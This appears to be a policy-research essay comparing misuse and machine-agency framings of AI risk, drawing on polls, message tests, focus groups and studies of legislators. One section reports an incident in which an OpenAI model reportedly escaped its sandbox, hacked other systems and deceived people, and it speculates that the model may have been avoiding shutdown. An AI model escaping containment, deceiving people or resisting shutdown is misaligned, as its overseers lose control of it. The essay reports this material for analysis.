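People at the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares surveyed heard a longer warning. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised objections for another 35, and then the audience asked questions. Besides the six-point rise in the average estimate of catastrophe, the share who strongly agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Attendees also became slightly more confident in their estimates.

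People new to the subject raised their estimates most, although they started with much the same estimates as people who knew it well. The simplest explanation is that a warning mostly affects people who haven't heard it before. If so, its effect on the public will shrink as the argument becomes familiar. The survey also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers don't show what they think will happen.

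The tone of a warning can also matter. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles on catastrophic risk from AI. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. 9% of its readers rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

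All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, by amounts that did not differ significantly. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, apparently because readers found it more credible and thought regulation more likely to work. Johanna admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses. There was also only one article for each tone, so some other feature of an article could have produced its effect. Every article covered both misuse and loss of control, so the experiment can't show which danger frightened people more.

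### Agreement with the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement. In early June Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

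Many who agreed probably thought extinction unlikely. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. In daily life, 68% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. People could also call the risk a global priority without accepting any particular law or burden. The statement did not specify how AI might cause extinction, so people who feared terrorists and people who feared rogue machines could both agree.

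Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses comments from 342 people who rejected the statement in a follow-up survey. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more, particularly climate change. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% against 28%). Another 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought AI was not a threat yet. About 9% said that people would control AI, and 5% said that AI could not cause harm, often because it had no feelings or consciousness.

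Only 3% mentioned science fiction. This is some evidence that films have not made the whole subject look ridiculous, although these people had not just heard AI compared to a film. The belief that a machine needs feelings to be dangerous may be a greater obstacle for the agency frame, but a speaker can point out that a chess program plays to win without having feelings.

Some people rejected the statement because they preferred the misuse frame. One thought governments using AI on their own people were a much greater danger than a rogue system, and another described AI as a tool that can be used for harm. A warning about misuse might persuade such people where a warning about machine agency would not. These few comments can't show how common this view is, and people's stated reasons are not always their real ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) goes further, casting doubt on whether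 talk of extinction can build a public movement, but this concerns which messages make people act rather than what they believe.

### What the events in a story change

Carro and Lagnado (2026) provide the clearest evidence on content in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, because they varied what happened in a story. British and American participants read about a theft from bank accounts and rated how much each party was to blame, from 0 to 100. In one version, a user told an AI system to make money by hacking the accounts (misuse). In another, the user asked it only to make money, and the system chose to hack (misalignment).

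People blamed the user far more than the AI for the misuse, by 87 to 47, and the AI more than the user for the misalignment, by 74 to 50. In a third version, the system also set its own goal, seeking money in order to gain power over society, but the ratings hardly changed, at 73 for the AI and 49 for the user. Blame depended on who had chosen the crime, and giving the machine more dramatic ambitions did not increase the blame it received, at least for a theft.

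Carro and Lagnado then added the company that developed the system to both stories. In the misuse story, the company found the danger in testing but released the system anyway. In the misalignment story, the company skipped the tests. Participants blamed the developer heavily in both stories, with no significant difference between them. They blamed the user less than when the story had no developer, but their ratings of the AI stayed about the same.

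Describing AI as an agent therefore need not excuse its makers, as long as people learn what the makers did. Campaigners for stricter rules on developers might be able to use either frame, although Carro and Lagnado asked about blame, not laws. An account that omits the developer is more likely to protect the company, whichever verbs it uses. Readers learn nothing new about who could have prevented a theft when "the model decided to hack the accounts" becomes "the model's output led to the hack", but they do when the account adds that the company skipped its safety tests.

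## Which messages make people willing to act

People who blame a company for a harm do not necessarily act. Most surveys on AI measure only blame, belief or worry, so campaign groups have begun to test which messages make people say they would sign a petition, contact a representative or join a campaign. None of these tests compares misuse and agency messages with equal stakes. In the closest comparison, an American survey, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, and messages about jobs and children did better than both.

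### Eighteen messages in competition

Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation, which works to mobilize the public on AI risk, ran that survey with three colleagues on October 20 and 21, 2025. As they explain in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each of 1,063 Americans then answered 15 MaxDiff questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages.

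The simplest way to score a message in such a test is:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

The respondents saw 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 messages, so each of the 18 appeared about 3,543 times. A message picked as best 1,100 times and as worst 700 times would score (1,100 − 700) / 3,543, or about 0.11. Scores run from −1 (always picked as worst) to 1 (always picked as best).

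Respondents choose one best and one worst message in every question, so the 18 scores average zero no matter how gripping the messages are overall. A low score means only that a message did worse than the others on the list.

Of the six messages, the one about jobs came first and the one about children second, while the one about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although it is last in every group according to the paper's abstract.

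Chance adds little error to these scores: the margin after about 3,500 showings is roughly 0.02, or somewhat more because the same people answered repeatedly. A bigger problem is that each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could distort its average. The mental health theme would have averaged zero without one message that did very badly: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." A clumsy line about extinction could have lowered the existential risk score in the same way. However, Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style, which makes unlucky wording a less likely explanation.

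The gap between weapons of mass destruction and existential risk is the most relevant result for comparing misuse and machine agency. Weapons of mass destruction usually bring to mind a terrorist or a hostile state, so their higher scores fit the idea that people respond more readily to a human villain. But existential risk is an outcome that either people or machines could cause. Weapons of mass destruction are also more familiar, since pictures of Hiroshima are widely known. The researchers suspect that worries about global security had raised the weapons scores at the time.

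The result is even less informative about automated weapons. Someone can fear a virus designed with AI and still want their own army to have armed drones. The messages on weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which the researchers put down to a worldview centred on security. These people may be willing to act, but they might push for a stronger defence rather than a treaty. The survey did not cover which remedy people would support.

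It also relied on people's guesses about what would move them. Participants in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw political action as the answer. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The winning theme may therefore be better at holding people's attention than at producing petitions. The three messages about children performed most consistently, and they did well even among people without children.

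An average can also hide the people most likely to act. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and sorted them into 20 groups by attitude to find groups that were both worried about AI and politically active. One group, the "World Guardians", which Seismic estimates at 31.2 million people, votes and signs petitions often. In that group, 57% worried about AI making decisions in warfare and 60% thought AI had too little regulation. A message about automated weapons might work better on them than on the general public, but Seismic did not test one.

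### Different lists, different winners

A different message did best in a randomized trial published in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. The trial tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* reports that AI's environmental impact was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, that jobs came much lower, and that human extinction came last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on LessWrong, gives four of the trial's index scores: 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. Because the top score is exactly 100, the scores are almost certainly relative to the top argument, and the 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act.

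The trial has some advantages over the MaxDiff survey. Social Change Lab registered its plans in advance, and it gave participants a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter signed. But that figure covers everyone in the trial, so it can't show which argument produced the signatures. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, only about 300 people read each argument. The order of closely ranked arguments would then be uncertain, but the gap between the environment and extinction arguments is probably too large to be due to chance.

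None of the six themes in the American survey was environmental, so its results don't show whether jobs are a more persuasive topic than the environment. Any ranking compares only the topics it includes, so a campaigner who reads that jobs are the most persuasive topic should check which others were tested.

The environmental result also suits the people who paid for the research. Social Change Lab listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders in *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects. According to ZNetwork, over a third of the fund's grants for 2026 have gone to campaigners working on data centres and AI. However, the researchers registered their plans in advance, which left them less freedom to choose a favourable analysis, and evidence from outside the trial is consistent with the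 result. Gallup found that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. In Seattle, residents sent more than 96,000 emails to the city council before it adopted a moratorium.

The proposal also listed AI warfare among the harms to be tested. A result for it would have been directly useful for judging a weapons frame, but ZNetwork's article gives none.

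*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that people's behaviour confirms the trial's ranking. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. But signing a petition takes a minute, while marching through London takes most of a day. The Pennsylvania petition is also one success selected from the efforts of more than 800 local groups, and some of the others must have failed.

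A better explanation of the difference may be that opponents of a data centre know where to object. The company needs planning permission and a water permit, which local officials can refuse, whereas someone worried about extinction has no similar hearing to attend. The users who switched chatbots during the Pentagon dispute also had something quick and obvious to do. If this explanation is right, a message about machine agency might work much better when it is tied to a specific vote or decision, but nobody has published a test of this.

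Ranking concerns by how much they worry people gives yet another order. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, a group that publishes psychological research and decision-making tools, asked 403 people about 16 concerns, ranging from scams to the possibility that AI systems suffer. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people substantially more than the rest, most of which scored about the same. All three are things that people do with AI, so the result agrees with the Quinnipiac poll in which more Americans were concerned about humans misusing AI than about AI agents acting autonomously. But the list left out data centres and the environment, which did best in Social Change Lab's trial. Worry also may not lead to political action, since a person who worries about scams may respond by screening calls rather than writing to Congress.

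Polls with separate questions on economic disruption and loss of control find similar levels of worry about each. Seismic found 57% of people concerned about jobs, while *From Catastrophic to Concrete* puts concern about loss of control at around 60% in various polls and describes it as steady. According to the LessWrong post, however, Seismic found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The figures most likely differ because the questions were worded differently. If 60% is closer to the truth, many people who ranked jobs far above existential risk in the MaxDiff test were worried about both, so their ranking must depend on something besides worry.

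### Why extinction messages rank low

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from psychology. People avoid reminders of death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a warning that AI could rapidly improve itself feels unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers say they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to messages about AI risk.

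The first explanation looks weak given the researchers' own evidence. In their Google data, searches for "AI suicide" surged in August 2025, after news reports linked a chatbot to the death of a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, though they had hardly moved after the 2023 extinction statement. The researchers admit that search data are a crude measure of public interest, but these stories were about death, and people looked for them. Unlike warnings of extinction, the stories described something that had already happened, to a child parents could easily picture.

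The researchers also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public attitudes even though nobody had experienced the catastrophe it showed. They answer that viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. On this account, people can respond to an enormous danger if they can connect it to a smaller real event.

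Extinction messages can also change minds without such help. At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, the median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. In Johanna's experiment, the most frightening article produced the largest increase in support for a pause. The MaxDiff result is compatible with both findings, because a message can be effective and still rank below one about people's children.

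Speakers don't have to choose between immediate harms and catastrophic risk. The LessWrong post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. This result doesn't establish how a speaker should move from one topic to the other.

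### The Hugging Face incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to make that transition. The American research firm held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July 2026 and again in August. Participants turned dials while they listened to a case for AI safety rules. The case began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks and ended with proposed regulations.

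In the first round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

The full extent of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became known between the two rounds. According to Engagious' brief account, an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", an isolated environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside, then hacked others and engaged in deception. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with this story. It reports that the change had a sizable persuasive effect, and that dangers that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

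Engagious does not say what the model had been told to do, which affects how well the incident illustrates machine agency. If the model broke out because hacking was the quickest way to finish its task, it was misaligned, since nobody wanted it to do that. If it broke out to avoid being shut down, the incident would be much closer to the standard story about losing control. If someone had told it to attack other computers, the incident would be partly misuse. People who hear only that "an AI escaped" will probably imagine that it was trying to avoid being shut down.

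The simplest reason the story worked better is that it described an incident that had already happened, while the executives were making predictions. Listeners also had to trust the executives, and in Seismic's five-country survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, against 33% who thought they did. Executives who keep developing a product they say could be catastrophic give listeners a reason to suspect exaggeration. Simple partisanship is a less convincing explanation for the conservatives' reaction, because Musk had worked in Trump's administration.

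The incident may not be the only reason the second script worked better, because Engagious also changed other parts of it. The firm replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants did not apply to themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. It also added an acknowledgment that the danger sounded like science fiction. The firm reports no sample sizes, and nobody heard the new script without the incident. A fair test would randomly assign people to hear the same script with the executives, with the incident, or with neither.

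After hearing the second script, participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films. Engagious thinks the script's mention of science fiction may have given them a familiar reference point. This is mild evidence against the fear that such films make the subject seem ridiculous. In these groups, the comparison came alongside a real case, which the films seem to have helped people understand.

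The script's section on future dangers began with misuse (people using AI to cause catastrophic harm, then to control others) and ended with machine agency (AI threatening humans by itself). No group heard these in a different order, so the tests can't show whether it is better to start with misuse. They do suggest that an audience unmoved by predictions can take the agency frame seriously after hearing about a specific event.

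But people may not need to believe in catastrophe to support AI policies. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The proposals in the final script included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, a way to switch systems off in a crisis, and tighter export controls on chips. Conservatives accepted specific measures like these more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that government would enforce the rules competently.

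A few conservative men raised the familiar worry that American rules would not restrain China. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. Their response is more encouraging than what Gallup found when it asked Americans about autonomous weapons that other nations had developed first, but it comes from a few people who had just heard a long argument for safety rules.

### Messages that stress human control

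Some communicators instead want people to think less about AI acting alone, because they believe this idea distracts from harms such as biased policing. The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, gives advice for this purpose in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), based on surveys, interviews and focus groups. It recommends describing AI as a computer process for finding patterns in data, adding that AI lacks human awareness, and explaining that people are involved at every stage.

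In the interviews and focus groups, participants who had said AI might one day take over seemed reassured when they read it was not conscious, and began to talk about it as a technology people could control. The institute counts this as progress because it wants to shift the conversation away from what it calls unrealized dystopian concerns.

The effects reported in FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) were modest, and none in its graphs was larger than about 7%. The institute ran survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, so the earliest answers came before ChatGPT was released. Participants read a short message or none at all. Two messages describing the people behind AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4% and 6.2% compared with the group that read nothing, though one of these results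 was only marginally significant.

All of those graphs concern beliefs. The questionnaires also covered support for regulation and how much a candidate's position on AI would affect people's votes, but the supplement doesn't show the effects on either. It therefore provides no evidence that emphasizing human control makes people more or less willing to act.

Under the agency frame, the reassurance rests on the mistaken belief that only a conscious machine can be dangerous. The claim that people are involved at every stage was also easier to defend in early 2023, before companies sold agents that carry out long tasks. The institute itself warns that denying AI human qualities can also backfire by making it seem objective and free of error.

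The institute's research also suggests a risk in relying on the misuse frame. In earlier interviews, it found that many people regard technology as a neutral tool. When AI does harm, they blame the person using it rather than the company that made it or the market it was made for. They then want individual "bad actors" controlled and underestimate the need to regulate the industry. A message about terrorists or scammers might strengthen this habit and lead people to support more policing but no new duties for developers.

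A speaker can probably avoid that result by mentioning the developer, since Carro and Lagnado found that people blame a reckless developer heavily even when a user chose to commit the crime. The habit FrameWorks describes may therefore depend partly on how often news stories about misuse leave the developer out.

### From everyday harms to catastrophic risk

If people are more willing to act on jobs, children and data centres than on extinction, campaigners who fear extinction could build a movement around everyday harms and hope that its victories also reduce catastrophic risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* sets out this spillover argument in some detail.

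People first act on a harm they recognize. Their pressure draws more attention to AI, and politicians facing complaints from several directions look for something to do. The measures they choose then also help against larger dangers. For example, public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. A government that can require a company to test whether its chatbot encourages self-harm has some of the staff and legal powers it would need to require tests for dangerous abilities.

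The paper compares this with environmental policy, where campaigns on air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into one cause. Trippenbach and colleagues present the comparison as an aid to thinking rather than a prediction. The dial tests slightly support the middle of the argument, since participants who did not fear catastrophe still supported testing and incident reporting. But Engagious had already chosen those measures and described them to participants, who might have asked for something else on their own.

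Whether the last step works depends heavily on the harm. Child safety is the most promising case. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes how the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager, led to public debate about harmful online content and then about how companies design their platforms. The Online Safety Act followed, and it lets ministers and the regulator Ofcom keep adding to the rules. But the Act covers online platforms. Using a similar law to govern a system that resists shutdown would be a much bigger step, and the post calls the overlap with catastrophic risk its least proven claim.

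Data centres are a harder case for the spillover argument. In 2021 Meta proposed a very large one near Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. The council approved it, but a local party opposed to the project won a majority, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of land that Meta needed, and the company withdrew in July 2022. According to ZNetwork, the Netherlands then restricted the largest data centres to two sites. The campaigners won a national rule, as the argument predicts, but the rule limits where companies may build and does nothing to make the AI systems trained there safer. If many countries adopted similar rules, they might slow AI development by limiting computing power, but one country's rules mostly encourage companies to build elsewhere.

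Messages about jobs look least promising, although they ranked first in the MaxDiff test. Workers who fear unemployment will reasonably ask for retraining, income support or limits on automation, and a government could grant all three without examining whether an AI system is safe. Trippenbach and colleagues list the measures they hope for in their discussion of suicide, but they give no equivalent list for jobs.

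They acknowledge that the plan could fail. A campaign about chatbots might end with parental controls or warning labels, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to deal with serious risks. Companies could also organize against it and portray public concern as a moral panic. They expect spillover only if campaigners deliberately connect each everyday harm to broader rules.

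They also partly agree with Anton Leicht's 2025 essay *Don't build an AI safety movement*. They accept that a popular movement devoted to catastrophic risk would be hard to build and might be counterproductive. But they think some public movement is necessary, because when few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves.

A broad movement may be harder to direct than to start. People who join because of their water bills have no particular reason to stay for a debate about testing AI models, and they may leave once the council rejects the data centre. The LessWrong post suggests that the public make AI impossible for politicians to ignore while experts draft the rules. This works only if the public accepts rules it did not ask for. Campaigners who use an everyday harm mainly to recruit people for another cause also risk losing trust if their recruits find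 out.

Another danger is that AI becomes one party's issue and the other party opposes whatever the movement supports. Clearer Thinking found no significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI, although with a sample of 403 it could easily have missed a weak one. The Pentagon dispute suggests that this could change quickly, since voters split by party when pollsters asked them to side with Anthropic or Hegseth. A campaign about children or data centres can recruit from both parties only while neither has adopted the issue.

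## How lawmakers and governments respond to each description

Public concern leads to a law only if legislators act on it, and legislators also hear from lobbyists, experts and party leaders. Researchers have tested what makes legislators pay attention to AI, but they compared frames other than misuse and machine agency. Government actions under each description also provide evidence, though it is harder to interpret.

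### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting legislators to a webinar about AI (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). They randomly varied what the emails contained. Some told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also emphasized either technological competition or ethics.

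The researchers measured engagement by counting webinar registrations, webinar attendance and clicks on links to further material. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. Stories were therefore at least as effective as expert information, even on a technical subject. The ethical and economic frames worked equally well, and Schiff and Schiff report that this was true in both parties.

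These percentages are relative to the control group, so they can make the effects sound larger than they are. If 5% of the control offices had engaged, for example, a 34% increase would bring the share to 6.7%, or about one extra office in every 60. The experiment could also have missed a modest difference between the two frames. At rates like these, with about 3,650 offices per frame, the margin of error on that difference would be about one percentage point, so nearly a fifth more offices could have engaged with one frame than with the other without a significant result.

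A click also shows only that someone in the office, possibly an assistant, was curious, not how the legislator will vote. The control email linked only to the think tank's website, so part of the increase may be because people are more inclined to click on a story or fact sheet.

The frames in the emails don't match misuse and machine agency. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. His case involved neither a person who intended harm nor a machine pursuing its own goal. Still, the experiment suggests that a campaigner can tell legislators about a specific incident without losing their attention. This fits the dial tests in which the Hugging Face incident moved voters more than executives' predictions did. But the emails went out a year before ChatGPT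 appeared, and offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were the most likely to respond, so legislators who now hear about AI every week may be harder to interest.

### Whether politicians follow the public

Legislators might also adopt a frame because the public is already using it. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for this effect in Twitter posts from 2017 to 2019, using about 4.9 million public posts with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress. He used keywords to identify posts about innovation, ethics and international competition, and tested whether members of Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

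The table shows how many extra posts by members of Congress were associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in public posts (a typical week-to-week variation). The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong.

| Subject of posts | Congress's average per week | Extra posts | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI posts | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
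| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress's attention to AI in general and to innovation, but has no special influence on its attention to ethics. The contrast between innovation and ethics is weaker than this suggests. Only the innovation estimate is statistically significant, but the two estimates differ by just 0.2 posts a week, which is probably within the margin of error.

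Over time, the share of Congress's AI posts about ethics grew from almost none to about half, while the share of the public's posts rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Something other than these public posts must have drawn Congress's attention to ethics, plausibly experts and advocacy groups. People who use the hashtag #AI are unlikely to be typical voters and may be more enthusiastic about the technology.

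Schiff warns that the results don't prove cause and effect, since the same news could prompt both the public and politicians to post. Influence did seem to run mainly from the public to Congress, because extra posts by Congress went with only 2.4% more posts by the public. But the data don't separate misuse from machine agency. The ethics category included racial bias, human rights and safety, and Schiff notes that a distinct "AI safety" frame became popular only later.

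State legislators also take cues from national politicians, according to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), which summarizes research on their agendas in general. Among their constituents, politically engaged partisans influence them most. A message that does well with the average voter may therefore matter less to legislators than one that appeals to their party's engaged partisans.

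### How AI becomes a party issue

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed laws on AI. They identify four things that can divide the parties: how supporters define the problem, what remedy they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

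Idaho's 2019 law on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial shows how much it can matter how a problem is defined. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. Some legislators denied that any such bias existed. The bill's Republican sponsor then emphasized that nobody could see how the software reached its results. An amended bill, which required openness but no longer proof of fairness, passed unanimously.

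In Colorado, by contrast, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI focused on discrimination and passed on a party-line vote. A year later, some Republicans who had opposed the bill supported limits on facial recognition in schools and policing. Six academics testified for those limits, and only two witnesses opposed them. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the parties cooperate more easily when AI seems to create a new problem than when it seems to worsen one they already argue about.

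The agency frame may have an advantage that message tests on voters don't measure, because loss of control isn't yet identified with either party. Misuse often involves police, armies, immigration or crime, on which the parties already have firm positions. Automated weapons may already be a partisan subject among legislators. In the survey, 65% of Democrats thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29% of Republicans. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so this 36-point gap has a margin of error of around 17 points, but even the low end, about 19 points, is a large difference. The survey included no comparable question about loss of control, so the agency frame's advantage is only a hypothesis.

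Any such advantage may also disappear once legislators have to choose a remedy. In the same survey, 73% of respondents agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, with little difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Illinois followed this pattern. Its legislature agreed in 2019 that employers must tell applicants when AI reviews their video interviews, but some Republicans objected in 2021 to a bill requiring certain employers to report applicants' race. Legislators warned about loss of control might likewise agree to a study but disagree about creating a power to shut systems down.

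Only about 2% of the invited legislators took the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. The case studies include only bills that passed, so they can't show which descriptions caused bills to fail.

A larger survey by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, covered 524 county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. It found a similar difference between beliefs and policy preferences, with Democrats and Republicans agreeing more about AI's likely effects than about policy. From 2022 to 2023, support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

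ChatGPT's release and months of alarming news coverage came between the surveys. The 25-point rise among Republicans suggests that events can change officials' minds faster than most messages do. But officials were reacting to a new product, to warnings about it and to one another, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from any particular description of the danger.

### From "safety" to "security"

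The British government changed how it described AI risk on February 14, 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of danger, all of which involve people misusing AI. It did not mention loss of control over AI systems.

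The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, but its remit did. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AI Now, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected that the institute's partnership with a defence laboratory signalled a turn towards military and national security uses of AI, which also carry serious risks.

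The government brought loss of control back into its explanation ten days after the announcement, when Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary science committee. Most of his letter repeated the examples of misuse, but near the end he cited an international scientific report led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". He said the government could not ignore them.

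The institute's research supports this. After the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* advertised jobs in three technical teams, one working on preventing misuse and two on loss of control. The latter two were a control team, which looked for safeguards that would hold even if a system tried to get around them, and an alignment team, which worked on making systems do what people intend. The trade association techUK (2025) reported that alignment and control was one of three priorities in the research agenda the institute published in May 2025. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 funded alignment projects under a programme to which it and its partners had committed £27 million.

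So a government can describe AI risk to the public mainly as misuse while continuing to pay for research on machine agency. The word "security" makes this easier because it covers protection both from people, such as thieves, and from an AI system that might copy itself to another computer. The new description clearly excluded work on bias, which belongs to neither frame. A policy's title can mislead, but the continuing research doesn't prove that the new name had no effect, because there was no second institute with the old name for comparison. Alignment might have received more money under the old name, or the government might have cut the institute if it had kept a name that ministers disliked.

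The name may matter more when a new government wants to change direction. The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Jacobson and colleagues cite the change as one sign that AI policy was becoming more partisan, along with Vice President JD Vance's remark at a Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. A British minister could drop the word "safety" and keep the research, but in the United States the word had become associated with one side, and an official who kept using it risked being seen as an opponent of the administration.

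### Briefing legislators on extinction

Staff at ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, meet legislators and tell them directly that AI could cause human extinction. By its own count, ControlAI had briefed more than 70 members of the United Kingdom's parliaments and assemblies by mid-May 2025. By December 2025, more than 100 members from several parties had signed its campaign statement.

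These figures show that many legislators will listen to a warning about extinction and then sign a statement, which some campaigners had doubted. ControlAI had no comparison group that heard a different message, so the figures don't show whether this warning works better than one about terrorists or hackers. Legislators who agree to a meeting are also probably more receptive than those who ignore the invitation. The two totals come from different dates, so dividing one by the other would not give a success rate.

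The statement contains more than a claim about extinction. It cites experts' warnings, praises the benefits of specialised AI, says that superintelligent systems would threaten national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A legislator could sign mainly because of the security warning, or because the governing Labour Party had already promised such regulation in its 2024 manifesto. The briefings had produced public commitments from individual legislators, but the government had still not introduced the promised bill when the number of supporters passed 100.

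An experiment by the political scientist Adam Zelizer shows how a campaign could measure its effect on lawmakers. As he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills in a southern state legislature, met about 75 legislators, and briefed each on four of the bills, chosen at random. He then compared support for the bills he had briefed each legislator on with support for the others, and found that a briefing made legislators more likely to cosponsor a bill.

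ControlAI or a similar group could adapt this design by inviting legislators to a general meeting about AI, then randomly assigning those who accept to one of two briefings. Half would hear how people could use AI to kill millions, and the other half would hear how an AI system could do so on its own. Both groups would receive the same policy proposal. Researchers could then count signatures, parliamentary questions and amendments over the following year. Even with a hundred legislators per group, they could detect only a large difference.

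### What laws and declarations call the dangers

Governments often name both dangers in official statements on AI risk. At a British summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The preamble to the EU's AI Act, adopted the following year, used the same phrase.

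The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a separate category of risk. Under the code, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models should assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code links loss of control to misalignment, deception and power-seeking. Weapons and cyberattacks mostly fit the misuse frame, while manipulation could fit either frame, depending on whether a person or the system initiates the deception.

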